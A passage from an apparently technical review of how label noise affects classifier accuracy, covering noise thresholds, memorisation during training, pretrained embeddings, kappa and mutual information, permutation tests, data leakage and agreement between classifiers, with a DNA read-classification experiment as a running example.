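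They compared the formula with experiments on three image collections: the handwritten digits of MNIST, the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, and ImageNet, which has many more classes. The formula predicted the accuracy of nearest-neighbour classifiers very well. They then tested convolutional neural networks, standard image classifiers that apply the same small filters across the whole picture. Under uniform noise, the networks' accuracy fell noticeably only as γ approached 90%. At γ = 90%, only 81% of the labels are wrong, so the fall began before the zero point, as expected with a finite neighbourhood.

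A network doesn't have a fixed number of neighbours, so they drew the theoretical curve for several values of *K* and found that the network's results followed the same pattern in most cases. A family of curves is easier to match than a single one, so this supports the general shape more than any exact prediction. The networks' class probabilities are more direct evidence. With 30% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, a network typically gave the right class a probability of around 73% and each wrong class around 3%, the same proportions as the labels in the training data.

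### Errors that cluster

The plurality argument holds only if the errors are spread out. In one of Drory and colleagues' examples, a network trained on MNIST with 20% of the labels changed at random still reached nearly 100% accuracy. When they changed the same share of labels in concentrated groups, accuracy was about 80%.

To produce the concentrated noise, the researchers trained a network on clean data and used its internal features to divide each class into *k* clusters of similar images. In each class, they chose one cluster and gave all its images the same wrong label. Ten clusters per class gave about 10% noise, and two gave about 50%.

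When wrong labels are concentrated in clusters, an input's neighbours are nearly all correctly labelled or nearly all mislabelled. Accuracy is then roughly 1 − γ, so it falls in a straight line, with no plateau or sudden drop. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because new examples in the bad region would also be mislabelled. The test was extreme in that every label in the chosen cluster was wrong. If only 30% were wrong, a vote among enough neighbours in the cluster would still give the right answer.

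Label errors can also do extra damage when they fall on influential examples. Drory and colleagues cite earlier work by Tomašev and Buza, who made an example's chance of a wrong label depend partly on how close it was to other examples. Nearest-neighbour classifiers were much less robust to this noise than to uniform noise.

A gradual decline in accuracy can therefore result from small neighbourhoods, many borderline inputs, a drifting cut-off or clustered errors. Adding data at the same noise level helps to distinguish these causes. It should flatten a decline caused by small neighbourhoods but have little effect on one caused by clustered errors.

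### Memorisation and stopping early

Early results on neural networks seemed contradictory. In 2016, Zhang and colleagues showed that large networks could easily fit completely random labels, but lost their accuracy on new examples when they did. In 2017, Rolnick and colleagues found that networks could learn well even when most labels were wrong. According to Drory and colleagues' summary, adding 100 noisy labels for every clean one on MNIST, or 10 for every clean one on CIFAR-10, reduced accuracy by only 10%.

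If the noisy labels on MNIST came from all ten digits equally, the right digit made up 10.9% of the labels and each wrong digit 9.9%. With so many labels, a lead of one percentage point can be enough for a classifier to learn the right digit. Rolnick and colleagues kept every clean label, so their result doesn't show what happens when noise replaces good data.

The two findings are consistent because a network learns the general pattern first and memorises the exceptions later. In *Phases of learning dynamics in artificial neural networks*, Feng and Tu (2021) followed this process in a small network trained on 4,000 MNIST digits, some with random labels. They measured time in epochs (complete passes through the training data) and found four phases.

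| Phase | Epochs in their example | What the network learns | Error on clean test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0 to 10 | The correctly labelled examples | Falls quickly |
| II | 10 to 70 | Little that is new | Stays low |
| III | 70 to 200 | The wrong labels as well | Rises quickly |
| IV | After 200 | Nothing more to fit | Stays high |

Each training step adjusts the network to reduce its loss on a small batch of examples. Correctly labelled images of a digit produce similar adjustments, which add up over many batches, while randomly labelled images produce conflicting adjustments, which largely cancel out. During the first phase, the network's error on the mislabelled examples rose slightly. It fitted the wrong labels only after it had fitted the correct ones.

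Stopping training in the second phase keeps the pattern and avoids the memorised errors. It can also make the same network break down suddenly rather than gradually as label noise increases. When Feng and Tu trained to the end, the test error rose almost linearly with the share of random labels. When they stopped at the best point, the error stayed nearly constant at low noise, then rose sharply past a threshold. With more than 85% of the labels random, the two test errors were close.

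They chose their best stopping point by finding the lowest point on the test curve, so a real user would probably do slightly worse. Drory and colleagues also stopped early on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so their formula may not match networks trained until they memorise all their training data.

Feng and Tu propose another remedy, which is to remove the high-loss examples during the second phase and continue training on the rest. They choose this phase because the network's losses on correctly and incorrectly labelled examples are furthest apart then. The method works less well near the zero point, where the correct labels no longer dominate early learning.

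Even a network that memorises wrong labels may keep useful features. Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, compared the hidden layers of networks trained with different amounts of label noise. They found each example's nearest neighbour in one network's hidden layer and measured how close the same pair was in another network's. If near neighbours in the first network's layer are also near in the second's, but not the other way round, the first network's layer carries more information.

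In large networks, moderate label noise left the hidden layers almost as informative as clean labels did. Most of the damage was in the output layer, which turns the hidden layers' features into class scores. Completely random labels, however, produced hidden layers less informative than those of an untrained network with random weights.

Network size also mattered. As Umar and colleagues made their networks wider, the test error fell, rose to a peak and fell again, and more label noise made the peak higher. A network near that peak can look unusually fragile, although a smaller or much larger one would have a lower test error with the same data. A researcher who tests only one network size could mistake the effect of this peak for a property of the noise.

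### Pretrained models

If label noise mainly harms the last layer, one defence is to learn the features without labels. In *An Embedding is Worth a Thousand Noisy Labels*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and colleagues (2025) used DINOv2, an image model trained on 142 million unlabelled pictures. It converts each picture into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that is similar for similar pictures. They kept DINOv2 fixed and trained only a simple classifier on the embeddings, so wrong labels couldn't affect the features.

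They tested a plain linear layer and their own nearest-neighbour method, which gives each training label a reliability score. The score is lower if it takes more neighbours to predict the label correctly, and labels with lower scores count for less in the vote. The table shows both methods' accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training images | Wrong labels | Linear layer | Weighted nearest neighbours |
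|---|---|---|---|
| Full training set | None added | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Full training set | 9%, by human annotators | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| Full training set | 40%, by human annotators | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 100 per class | None added | 97.0% | 98.2% |
| 100 per class | 60%, random | 81.2% | 96.8% |
| 50 per class | None added | 95.1% | 97.3% |
| 50 per class | 60%, random | 68.4% | 93.1% |

The human errors came from real annotators, whose mistakes are more likely than random ones to cluster among confusing pictures. Even so, the linear layer's accuracy fell by only about six percentage points when 40% of the labels were wrong. Some loss functions designed for noisy labels raised it to as high as 98.3%.

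Good features didn't protect the linear layer when data were scarce. Increasing the training set from 50 to 100 images per class recovered nearly 13 points at 60% noise. The layer may have memorised the wrong labels, since a linear rule can fit every label when each image has 1,024 features and there are only 500 or 1,000 training images. Di Salvo and colleagues did stop training early, but they chose the stopping point using only 250 examples, whose labels were also noisy.

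The nearest-neighbour method did much better on the small training sets because the right label only had to be the most common one among the neighbours. When 60% of the labels are random errors across ten classes, 40% are still right and each wrong class has less than 7%. If the embedding groups the classes well, a few dozen neighbours are more than enough to identify the right label.

The advantage shrinks when the embedding separates the classes poorly. On a seven-class set of skin images, which differ greatly from DINOv2's training images, the linear layer's accuracy fell from 78.8% to 60.2% with 60% random label errors. The nearest-neighbour method started lower, at 73.1%, but fell only to 70.0%, which made it the more accurate of the two on noisy labels.

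The tests with ten classes show that pretrained features can lengthen the plateau considerably. They don't show how steeply accuracy falls at the end of it, because none of them came near the zero point of 90% wrong labels. Pretraining cannot move the zero point if the classifier has only the noisy labels from which to learn which name belongs to which group of images.

### Theories that predict a sudden transition

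Several researchers have applied the term "phase transition", which physicists use for an abrupt change such as water freezing, to label noise. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Learning with Noisily Labeled Data*, Xu, Qian and colleagues (2021) studied two classes in which some examples have correct labels and the rest have labels chosen by coin toss. During the first epoch, when training uses each example only once, the effects of the random labels average out to zero, so they slow learning without pushing it in a wrong direction. They proved that the expected loss on correct labels after this epoch shrinks roughly in proportion to log(*m*)/*m*, where *m* is the number of correctly labelled examples.

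In later epochs the network sees the same random labels again and can start to memorise them. The paper's second result is that further training remains safe if the share of correct labels is above a certain bound. The bound falls as the dataset grows, which agrees with the voting calculation.

The theorem guarantees nothing below the bound. Xu and colleagues write that more training "could" then increase the test error, but don't prove that it must. The bound also contains an unspecified constant, so nobody can use it to calculate the noise level for a real dataset. The proof assumes that the network's outputs and adjustments stay within fixed limits, and that the loss is steep wherever it is well above its minimum. These assumptions may not hold throughout the training of a real network.

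Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, derived a much sharper transition for synthetic data, in which an AI model supplies the labels. A share *p* of those labels is wrong. A second system, the verifier, then selects which examples to keep. It keeps a correctly labelled example with probability φ and a wrongly labelled one with probability ψ. The breakdown point is

*p*\* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

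This is majority voting again. The surviving correct examples make up (1 − *p*)φ of the original data, and the surviving wrong ones make up *p*ψ. These shares are equal when *p* = *p*\*. Without selection, φ and ψ are equal and *p*\* is 50%, the usual limit for two classes. A verifier that keeps every correct example and a quarter of the wrong ones raises *p*\* to 80%. If 70% of the labels are wrong, that verifier leaves a training set with 63% correct labels.

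Feng and colleagues proved that accuracy is 100% below *p*\* and 0% above it. Accuracy here means agreement with the best possible classifier, so 100% is attainable even when the classes overlap. An accuracy of 0% means the classifier has learned completely inverted answers.

The theorem requires two equally common classes, inputs with very many dimensions, a linear classifier and unlimited data. The verifier must also judge each example independently. The inputs may follow a Gaussian mixture, in which each class forms a bell-shaped cloud around its own centre. Feng and colleagues attribute the sharpness to the unlimited data. In the voting table, the curve likewise approaches a vertical step at 50% as the number of neighbours grows.

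In simulations that matched these assumptions closely, with plenty of data from a Gaussian mixture, classifiers switched abruptly from near-perfect accuracy to worse than chance at about the predicted point. In smaller simulations, accuracy changed gradually, and more data didn't always improve it. When the verifier's dividing line was 15 degrees off, accuracy peaked at around 10,000 training examples and then declined. This is probably because such a verifier lets through errors mainly on one side of the true boundary, and the classifier learns that bias more exactly from a larger training set.

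Feng and colleagues also trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to calculate five numbers called eigenvalues from a 5 × 5 table. An answer counted as correct if its total error was below 1%. A first model trained on 200,000 true examples supplied the synthetic answers. A new model trained on ten million of these without selection did worse than the first. As the verifier improved, accuracy rose steadily instead of jumping, and passed the first model's when *p*\* reached about 0.65.

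They write that this is close to the first model's error rate, as the theory predicts. But their table lists that model's accuracy as 20.2% at the same tolerance, an error rate of about 80%. The theory also assumes two classes, so all wrong answers for a given input are the same. Wrong eigenvalues can differ from one another, so the right answer can win the vote even when most answers are wrong.

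In the last experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 2, a pretrained language model, on its own summaries of news articles. They scored each summary by how many words it shared with a human-written one, so there was no clear line between right and wrong. Verifiers with a higher *p*\* again led to better models, but there was no sudden transition. A fine-tuned Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2 but was worse at judging Llama 2's summaries. Outside the two-class setting, *p*\* has so far been more useful for ranking verifiers than for predicting where a model will break down.

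## Testing whether one classifier's correct answers reflect learning

A classifier whose accuracy has fallen to chance may be guessing, repeating a default prediction, or following a relation it learned in reverse. A high score can also mislead, because correct answers may come from what the model knew before training or from a feature that just happens to occur with the right class. The confusion matrix can separate the simplest of these cases. Separating the others requires retraining or new validation examples, so those checks come later.

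### Per-class accuracy and the spread of predictions

An experimenter can begin by counting how many examples of each class the classifier gets right and how many it assigns to each class in total. Karr and Ruane published matrices that give both counts for the 6,000 validation reads after training on undamaged reads.

| Classifier | Adeno right | COVID right | SARS right | Accuracy | Reads assigned to Adeno, COVID, SARS |
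|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 78.3% | 86.7% | 75.8% | 80.25% | 1,877, 2,062, 2,061 |
| Neural network | 82.5% | 87.1% | 58.4% | 75.95% | 2,241, 2,083, 1,676 |
| Decision tree | 79.1% | 78.4% | 66.0% | 74.47% | 2,097, 1,958, 1,945 |
| Random forest | 87.2% | 91.6% | 79.1% | 85.93% | 2,030, 2,103, 1,867 |

The forest scores about six points lower on these new reads than on its training reads, while the other three lose less than 1.5 points. The published matrices contain two errors, corrected here. The network's matrix shows 98 COVID reads assigned to Adeno, but its totals imply 59. The forest's matrix gives 2,020 as the total for Adeno, but its entries add up to 2,030.

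A classifier that labels every read Adeno gets 100%, 0% and 0% of the three classes right and assigns all 6,000 reads to one class, so either the per-class accuracies or the number of reads assigned to each class reveals the problem. Only the per-class accuracies reveal random guessing. A classifier that guesses each genome with equal probability assigns about 2,000 reads to each, as a good classifier does, but gets only a third of each genome's reads right.

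Some broken classifiers choose a default class most of the time, but not always. Suppose one assigns 95% of all reads to Adeno at random. It gets 95% of the Adeno reads right, which beats all four classifiers in the table, but it also assigns 95% of the COVID and SARS reads to Adeno. The undamaged Bayes classifier assigns 78.3% of the Adeno reads to Adeno and only 7.8% of the others. The gap between those two rates is evidence of learning, but the first rate alone is not.

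### Scores that subtract chance

Four classifiers at fourteen corruption levels give 56 confusion matrices, which are hard to compare by eye, so it helps to summarize each one with a number that is zero when the classifier has learned nothing. Let *n*ᵢⱼ be the number of examples of class *i* that the classifier assigns to class *j*, *r*ᵢ the total of row *i*, *c*ⱼ the total of column *j*, *N* the number of examples and *K* the number of classes.

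Balanced accuracy is the average of the per-class accuracies:

balanced accuracy = (1/*K*) Σ *n*ᵢᵢ/*r*ᵢ.

A classifier that ignores its input has a balanced accuracy of 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of classes, regardless of how common each class is. In Maurino's shopping data, always predicting "no purchase" gives 84.5% accuracy but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

Cohen's kappa, which psychologists use to measure how far two people agree when they sort the same items, compares accuracy *A* with the accuracy *E* that the classifier would reach if it gave the same number of answers of each kind but handed them out at random:

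κ = (*A* − *E*)/(1 − *E*), where *E* = Σ (*r*ᵢ/*N*)(*c*ᵢ/*N*).

Kappa is 1 for a perfect classifier, 0 at the level of chance and negative below it.

Mutual information measures how much the classifier's answer reduces uncertainty about the true class, whether or not the answer is right:

*I* = Σ (*n*ᵢⱼ/*N*) log₂(*n*ᵢⱼ*N*/(*r*ᵢ*c*ⱼ)).

The sum runs over all cells of the matrix, and empty cells count as zero. With three equally common classes, the maximum is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

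The undamaged Bayes classifier has this matrix.

| True class | Adeno | COVID | SARS | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adeno | 1,566 | 96 | 338 | 2,000 |
| COVID | 58 | 1,734 | 208 | 2,000 |
| SARS | 253 | 232 | 1,515 | 2,000 |
| Total | 1,877 | 2,062 | 2,061 | 6,000 |

The diagonal sums to 4,815, so *A* is 80.25%. Each row holds a third of the reads and the column shares sum to 1, so *E* is 1/3. Kappa is then (0.8025 − 0.3333)/0.6667 = 0.70, and the mutual information is 0.71 bits.

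For the classifier that always answers Adeno, *A* and *E* are both 1/3, so kappa is zero. Each nonzero cell holds 2,000 reads, in a row of 2,000 and a column of 6,000. The ratio inside the logarithm, 2,000 × 6,000/(2,000 × 6,000), equals 1, so its logarithm is zero and the mutual information is too.

An inverted classifier that gets 200 reads of each genome right and splits the other 1,800 evenly between the two wrong answers has a negative kappa. Its answers are still informative, because each one makes the class it names less likely. The last row of the next table describes a classifier that identifies every Adeno read and always swaps COVID and SARS.

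| Classifier | Accuracy | Kappa | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes, undamaged data | 80.25% | 0.70 | 0.71 bits |
| Always Adeno | 33.3% | 0 | 0 bits |
| Inverted | 10% | −0.35 | 0.22 bits |
| COVID and SARS swapped | 33.3% | 0 | 1.58 bits |

The classifier that swaps two names scores as badly on accuracy and kappa as the one that always answers Adeno, even though it separates the three genomes perfectly. Mutual information can't replace kappa, because a classifier that swaps two names scores as well on it as a perfect one. An experimenter needs kappa to check whether the answers are right and mutual information to check whether they depend on the input.

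Given the base frequencies at 90% corruption, classifiers in the DNA experiment should call nearly every read Adeno, but do so less often for real Adeno reads (78%) than for SARS and COVID reads (98% or more). That would give a kappa of about −0.1 and a mutual information of at least 0.1 bits, whereas always giving the same answer would score zero on both. The confusion matrices from Karr and Ruane's runs at 90% corruption would show which of the two occurred.

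If the classes are equally common and a network reproduces uniform label noise in its answers, its kappa equals the signal factor λ. Kappa would then fall in a straight line as the share of wrong labels rises, from 1 with no wrong labels to 0 at the zero point. A classifier whose kappa stays above that line has averaged out some of the label errors.

Kappa is harder to compare between datasets with different class balances. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of each of two classes right. With equal classes, kappa is 0.80. With 950 negatives and 50 positives, kappa is only 0.43, because 90% accuracy is not far above the 82.4% expected by chance. Balanced accuracy is 90% in both cases.

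Mutual information has a different weakness. Chance alone makes it positive, by about (*K* − 1)²/(2*N* ln 2) bits on average. With three classes, that is a negligible 0.0005 bits for 6,000 examples but nearly 0.1 bits for 30.

### Permutation tests

To learn how high a score can rise by luck, an experimenter can shuffle the labels among the examples and compute the score again. Shuffling leaves the number of examples in each class unchanged but breaks the relation between inputs and labels. After *B* shuffles,

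*p* = (1 + the number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels)/(*B* + 1).

With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible *p* is 0.001.

Biologists had long used this test when Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, analysed it alongside a new one, which shuffles each feature's values separately among examples of the same class. This keeps each feature's relation to the class but breaks the relations between features, so a change in performance means the classifier was using combinations of features. The idea could be adapted to the DNA reads by shuffling the order of the bases within each validation read, which preserves the base frequencies but destroys the patterns in pairs and triplets. If classifiers trained at 50% corruption scored as well on the shuffled reads as on the originals, they must have been relying on base frequencies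 alone.

The experimenter must also decide when to shuffle the labels. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) describes two methods. The quick method tests whether one particular classifier beats chance. It trains the classifier once, stores its predictions on held-out examples and shuffles only the labels of those examples. The slow method tests whether the training procedure can find any relation between inputs and classes. It shuffles all the labels, training and held-out, and trains a new classifier after every shuffle. The paper recommends the slow method for detecting differences between classes, but calls the distinction subtle and has no formal analysis to support the choice.

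The quick method is usually enough for a single classifier in a degradation experiment, because the clean validation set is not used in training. The method needs only the stored predictions, and it handles default predictions correctly. For example, a classifier that always predicts Adeno gets exactly 2,000 reads right after every shuffle, so *p* is 1.

The quick method is less reliable with cross-validation, in which the examples take turns as training and test data. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) simulated datasets whose inputs had no relation to the outcome. At a nominal 5% level, the quick method wrongly detected a relation in 7.8% of them, and in 10.5% when there were 100 features. Retraining after each shuffle brings the rate back to its nominal level.

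A larger error arises when researchers try several classifiers, pick the best and run the permutation test only on that one. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (Alve, 2026) simulated studies of 40 people with no real effect. Testing only the best of eight classifiers gave false positives in 24% of the studies, compared with 4% when the whole search was repeated after every shuffle. These rates are rough because each comes from only 25 to 30 simulated studies. The best of eight useless classifiers usually looks better than a single useless one, and repeating the search allows for this. *Spectral and Directed Connectivity EEG Markers for Classifying Alzheimer’s Disease* applies the same rule to brain recordings, repeating feature selection and tuning after each of 1,000 shuffles and using balanced accuracy as the score.

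### When training on shuffled labels produces a good classifier

Another design shuffles only the training labels and scores the new classifiers against the true validation labels. Similarly, *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), which trains classifiers on the internal states of language models, randomly swapped the label names within each group of related training examples, refitted the classifier 1,000 times and tested it each time on the same correctly labelled benchmark. This design resembles the most corrupted level of a label noise experiment, where the training labels contain no information.

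Accuracy after training on shuffled labels can vary widely between runs. Suppose two classes form two equal, well-separated groups, and the training labels are half A and half B. If shuffling happens to give one group more As, the other must have more Bs. A classifier that follows the majority in each group will then score either 100% or 0% on clean validation examples, with equal probability, even though the shuffled labels carry no information about the classes.

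The quick permutation test would give that classifier a tiny *p*-value because its answers match the true classes far more closely than random guesses would. But they match only because the two groups happened to get the right names. The whole classifier is coincidentally correct, and no test on its predictions can reveal this. The experimenter has to repeat the run with freshly corrupted labels. If the training data contain no information, about half of the repetitions will score 0%.

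The same example shows why the slow method also shuffles the validation labels. If the experimenter scores the shuffled runs against the true labels, half of them match the well-trained classifier's 100%, so *p* is about 0.5. Against shuffled validation labels, even a classifier that separates the groups perfectly gets only about half of the answers right, so the well-trained classifier's 100% is clearly higher.

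### Better than chance but useless

A classifier that is barely better than guessing can still have a small *p*-value if it is tested on enough reads. With 6,000 validation reads from three equally common genomes, guessing gives 2,000 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of √(6,000 × 1/3 × 2/3) = 36.5. A classifier with 34.6% accuracy gets 2,076 right, which is 2.1 standard deviations above chance, so *p* is about 0.02. But that is only 76 more correct answers than guessing gives on average, and the classifier's kappa is 0.02.

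With 60 validation reads, a classifier would need about 27 correct answers, or 45%, to reach significance at the 5% level. A nearly worthless classifier and a moderately useful one can therefore have the same *p*-value if their validation sets differ in size, so an experimenter should report kappa alongside the *p*-value.

Running more tests makes a false positive more likely. Karr and Ruane ran four classifiers at five corruption levels from 75% upwards, so testing every combination would take 20 tests. Even if no classifier had learned anything, one of the 20 would be expected to pass at the 5% level. Alve adjusts for this with Holm's method, which requires smaller *p*-values when there are more tests.

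Treating similar examples as independent can also exaggerate the evidence. In another of Alve's simulations, each person contributed 8 to 30 similar records. Tests that treated the records as independent found a nonexistent effect in 70 to 80% of the studies, and adding people didn't reduce that rate. Shuffling labels between people instead of between records reduced it to between 2.5 and 10%. The DNA experiment likewise has 6,000 validation reads but only one adenovirus genome, so shuffling reads can't show whether a classifier would recognise other adenoviruses.

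Failure to beat chance also needs careful interpretation, because accuracy is an insensitive measure of differences between classes. In *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2016) simulated datasets of 40 examples and 23 features, with two classes whose averages differed slightly. Tests that compared the averages directly detected the difference more often than tests based on a classifier's accuracy. With 40 examples, accuracy can change only in steps of 2.5 percentage points, so it misses small effects. Using formulas from the 2016 paper on two-sample testing, they also calculated that a test based on a standard linear classifier's accuracy needs at least 6.3 times as many examples to be as sensitive as a direct comparison. That figure applies to large samples with half the data held out for testing.

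Coarse steps in the score are not a problem with 6,000 validation reads. The criticism still matters near the zero point, where the classifier may score at chance because it missed a weak signal remaining in the training data. Comparing the classes' base frequencies directly would be a better way to look for that signal.

### What the model knew before training

Karr and Ruane's classifiers start with no information about viruses, so any information they have about the three genomes must come from the training reads. A pretrained model, however, may already be able to do the task before any task training. For language models, subtracting the score that the same model gets on the validation examples without task training isn't enough to control for this.

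A language model can classify text after seeing a few labelled examples in its prompt, without any change to the model. This is called in-context learning. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested it with six models, the largest being GPT-3, on 26 datasets covering tasks such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. The paper compared prompts that had examples with true labels, normally 16 of them, with prompts that had the same number of randomly labelled examples and prompts that had none.

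Performance was usually much better with correctly labeled examples than with no examples. Replacing the true labels with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points, averaging 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. The random labels were drawn uniformly from all the classes, so λ was zero and the labels contained no information about the right answers.

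With two classes, a classifier that learned only from labels that were always wrong would reverse its answers. Given such labels, GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, still kept 97% of its gain from the examples on multiple-choice questions. On classification tasks, its performance fell by nearly 10%, but it did better than with no examples.

The examples helped mainly by showing the model what kind of task it had to do. When Min and colleagues replaced the example texts with unrelated sentences, performance fell by 3 to 16 points in most of their set-ups. Replacing the class names with random English words lowered performance by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label from the text, but by at most 2 points when it had to predict the text from each label.

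A fair test of learning therefore compares all three conditions. The improvement from no examples to randomly labelled examples measures how much the model gains from recognising the task, and the further improvement with true labels measures how much it learns from the labels. Suppose a model scores 50% with no examples, 75% with random labels and 78% with true ones. Comparing only the first and last scores would attribute all 28 points to learning from the labels, which accounts for only 3 of them.

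Later research limits how far Min and colleagues' result applies. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) describes work from 2023 which found that models can recognise a familiar task without correct labels, but can also learn relations between inputs and labels that were not available from pretraining. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) makes the same distinction and cites studies in which models learned mathematical functions they had never seen. On language tasks, *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) found that mismatched labels weakened the effect of the examples and lowered accuracy.

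An experimenter studying degraded labels with a current language model should therefore choose a task that the model can't already know, such as an invented rule with meaningless class names. The model should then score at chance when the labels are random. If it scores higher, some of its correct answers come from something other than the labels, and the breakdown curve will level off too high.

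### Shortcuts and leaked answers

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with a class in the available data but isn't what the classifier is supposed to detect. If every dog in a photo collection is outdoors and every cat is indoors, a classifier can score 100% by telling outdoor scenes from indoor ones. Testing it on photos of dogs on sofas would expose the shortcut, but testing it on more photos from the same collection would not, because the same pattern would hold there.

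Degrading the training data can itself create a shortcut. In Karr and Ruane's experiment, the classifiers that defaulted to the one protected genome had apparently learned to separate intact DNA from scrambled DNA. If the validation reads had been scrambled in the same way, a classifier that recognised all the intact reads and guessed between the other two genomes could have scored up to 67%, with a kappa of 0.5. On clean reads, where the shortcut fails, the classifiers scored 33%, with a kappa of zero.

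Leakage is a related fault, in which information about the answers gets into the inputs or the training procedure. Korkmaz built a small example with 40 people, three measurements per person and predictors that were mostly noise. The classifier's AUC was 0.54, close to chance. Adding a feature that gave the share of each person's measurements labeled "case" raised the AUC to 0.92. On real gene-activity data from several studies, a procedure with leakage scored 0.791 and one without it scored 0.611. The difference of 0.18 was stable over 20 repetitions, with a 95% interval from 0.172 to 0.186.

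The quick permutation test can't detect leakage. In Korkmaz's simulations without any real signal, it gave a significant result in 92 to 100% of the datasets with three kinds of leakage, because the leakage had created an actual relation between predictions and labels.

Retraining on shuffled labels can catch some leaks. *PRAISE* (2026), a guide for scientists who apply published AI models, recommends it when a score looks too good. If the retrained model still does much better than chance, the likely cause is leakage or an error in the procedure. But the shuffle has to come before every step that uses the labels. If the experimenter calculates Korkmaz's extra feature after shuffling, the feature leaks the shuffled labels and the score stays suspiciously high. If the feature already exists, shuffling breaks its relation to the labels, so the score falls to chance and the test misses the leak.

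When researchers can't remove a suspected shortcut from the inputs, they can sometimes remove the people or objects that have it, though this rules out only a shortcut they have thought of. Alve trained classifiers to separate 23 people with depression from 32 without it using their wrist movements, and reached an AUC of 0.928 (*p* = 0.005). Some of the patients were in hospital, where the daily routine could change how people move. The result was still significant without the hospitalised participants (*p* = 0.0089), so hospital life can't be the whole explanation.

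In the DNA experiment, a classifier could do well partly by recognising stretches of sequence it saw in training. The training reads begin, on average, every 15 to 17 bases along each genome, so a typical validation read shares most of its 101 bases with at least one training read. Training on reads from one part of each genome and validating on reads from the rest would show how much of the accuracy depends on this overlap.

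### Errors in the validation labels

All of these tests assume that the validation labels are right. If a share *e* of them is wrong, with every wrong class equally likely, a classifier can match a label in two ways. It can be right about an example with a correct label, or wrong in the same way as an incorrect label. If its true accuracy is *A*, its measured accuracy is

*A*′ = (1 − *e*)*A* + (1 − *A*)*e*/(*K* − 1) = *e*/(*K* − 1) + λ*A*, where λ = 1 − *eK*/(*K* − 1).

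This is the signal factor again, applied to the validation labels. The table shows the measured accuracy for three equally common classes.

| Classifier | True accuracy | 10% wrong labels | 30% wrong labels | 66.7% wrong labels | 80% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 90% | 70% | 33.3% | 20% |
| Bayes, undamaged data | 80.25% | 73.2% | 59.1% | 33.3% | 24.0% |
| Always Adeno | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
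| Inverted | 10% | 13.5% | 20.5% | 33.3% | 38% |

Below the zero point, the errors move every score towards chance without changing the order of the classifiers. A breakdown would therefore appear at the same corruption level, but with a smaller drop. If *e* is known, the true accuracy is (*A*′ − *e*/(*K* − 1))/λ. Kappa shrinks by the factor λ when the classes are equally common, so detecting a weak signal takes about 1/λ² times as many validation examples, or 3.3 times as many when 30% of the labels are wrong.

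Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved a more general version. If the chance of each error depends only on the true class, and the right label remains more common than any particular wrong one, then no classifier can be expected to score above 1 − *e* on new noisy labels, and only a perfect classifier reaches this limit. They conclude that noisy validation labels are good enough to choose between classifiers. With 1,000 such labels, there is at most a 1% chance that the measured score is more than 4.8 percentage points too high.

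The limit doesn't apply to the training examples, because a classifier can memorise them. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with eight possible inputs, two classes and 25% wrong labels. A classifier trained on eight examples, one for each input, matches all its training labels, including the two wrong ones, so its true accuracy is 75%. With 32 examples, the best classifier can match only 75% of the training labels, but it gives each input its most common label and is right about every input. By the formula, the two classifiers would score 62.5% and 75% on new noisy labels, which ranks them correctly.

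The proof fails when the errors depend on the input as well as the class, as they do with concentrated noise. Suppose a tenth of the examples form a recognisable group, and the labellers got every one of them wrong in both the training and validation sets. A classifier that learns the mistake scores 100% on the validation set, though it is right only 90% of the time, while one that is always right scores 90%. The worse classifier therefore gets the higher validation score, and collecting more labels from the same source won't help. The experimenter needs some labels from a source that doesn't make the same mistakes, such as a laboratory test or a second group of experts.

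## Comparing several classifiers to see whether they err alike

Agreement between classifiers is evidence that they are right only if they would have disagreed when wrong. Karr and Ruane's four classifiers agreed closely when most of their answers were right, and again when all four labelled nearly every read Adeno, so agreement alone can't distinguish the two cases. An experimenter also needs to know how often the classifiers would agree given their accuracy alone, and which labels they give the examples they get wrong.

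### The agreement to expect from accuracy

Two classifiers agree if both are right or if both give the same wrong answer. Suppose their accuracies are *A*₁ and *A*₂ and their errors are independent. Both are right with probability *A*₁*A*₂ and both are wrong with probability (1 − *A*₁)(1 − *A*₂). If each spreads its errors evenly over the *K* − 1 wrong classes, two wrong answers match 1/(*K* − 1) of the time, so

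expected agreement = *A*₁*A*₂ + (1 − *A*₁)(1 − *A*₂)/(*K* − 1).

For two classifiers with 80% accuracy on three equally common classes, this gives 0.64 + 0.04/2 = 0.66.

The DNA classifiers agreed more than this. Karr and Ruane published the classifiers' accuracies after training on undamaged reads, but they published exact agreement counts only for the experiment that mixed two kinds of damage. In the mildest run of that experiment, about 95% of the training reads were untouched and most of the others had only 5% of their bases changed, so the classifiers' accuracies in that run should be close to the published ones.

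| Classifiers | Expected agreement | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Network and tree | 59.6% | 72.7% |
| Network and forest | 67.0% | 81.4% |
| Tree and forest | 65.8% | 78.8% |

Uneven errors explain little of the gap. All the classifiers mistake Adeno reads for SARS more often than for COVID, for example, which makes their wrong answers match more often. Calculating the expected figures from the full confusion matrices instead of the accuracies accounts for this, but raises them by less than two points. The errors of even well-trained classifiers therefore overlapped considerably.

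### Wrong answers in common

A more direct measure uses only the examples that both classifiers get wrong:

match rate = (examples with the same wrong answer)/(examples both get wrong).

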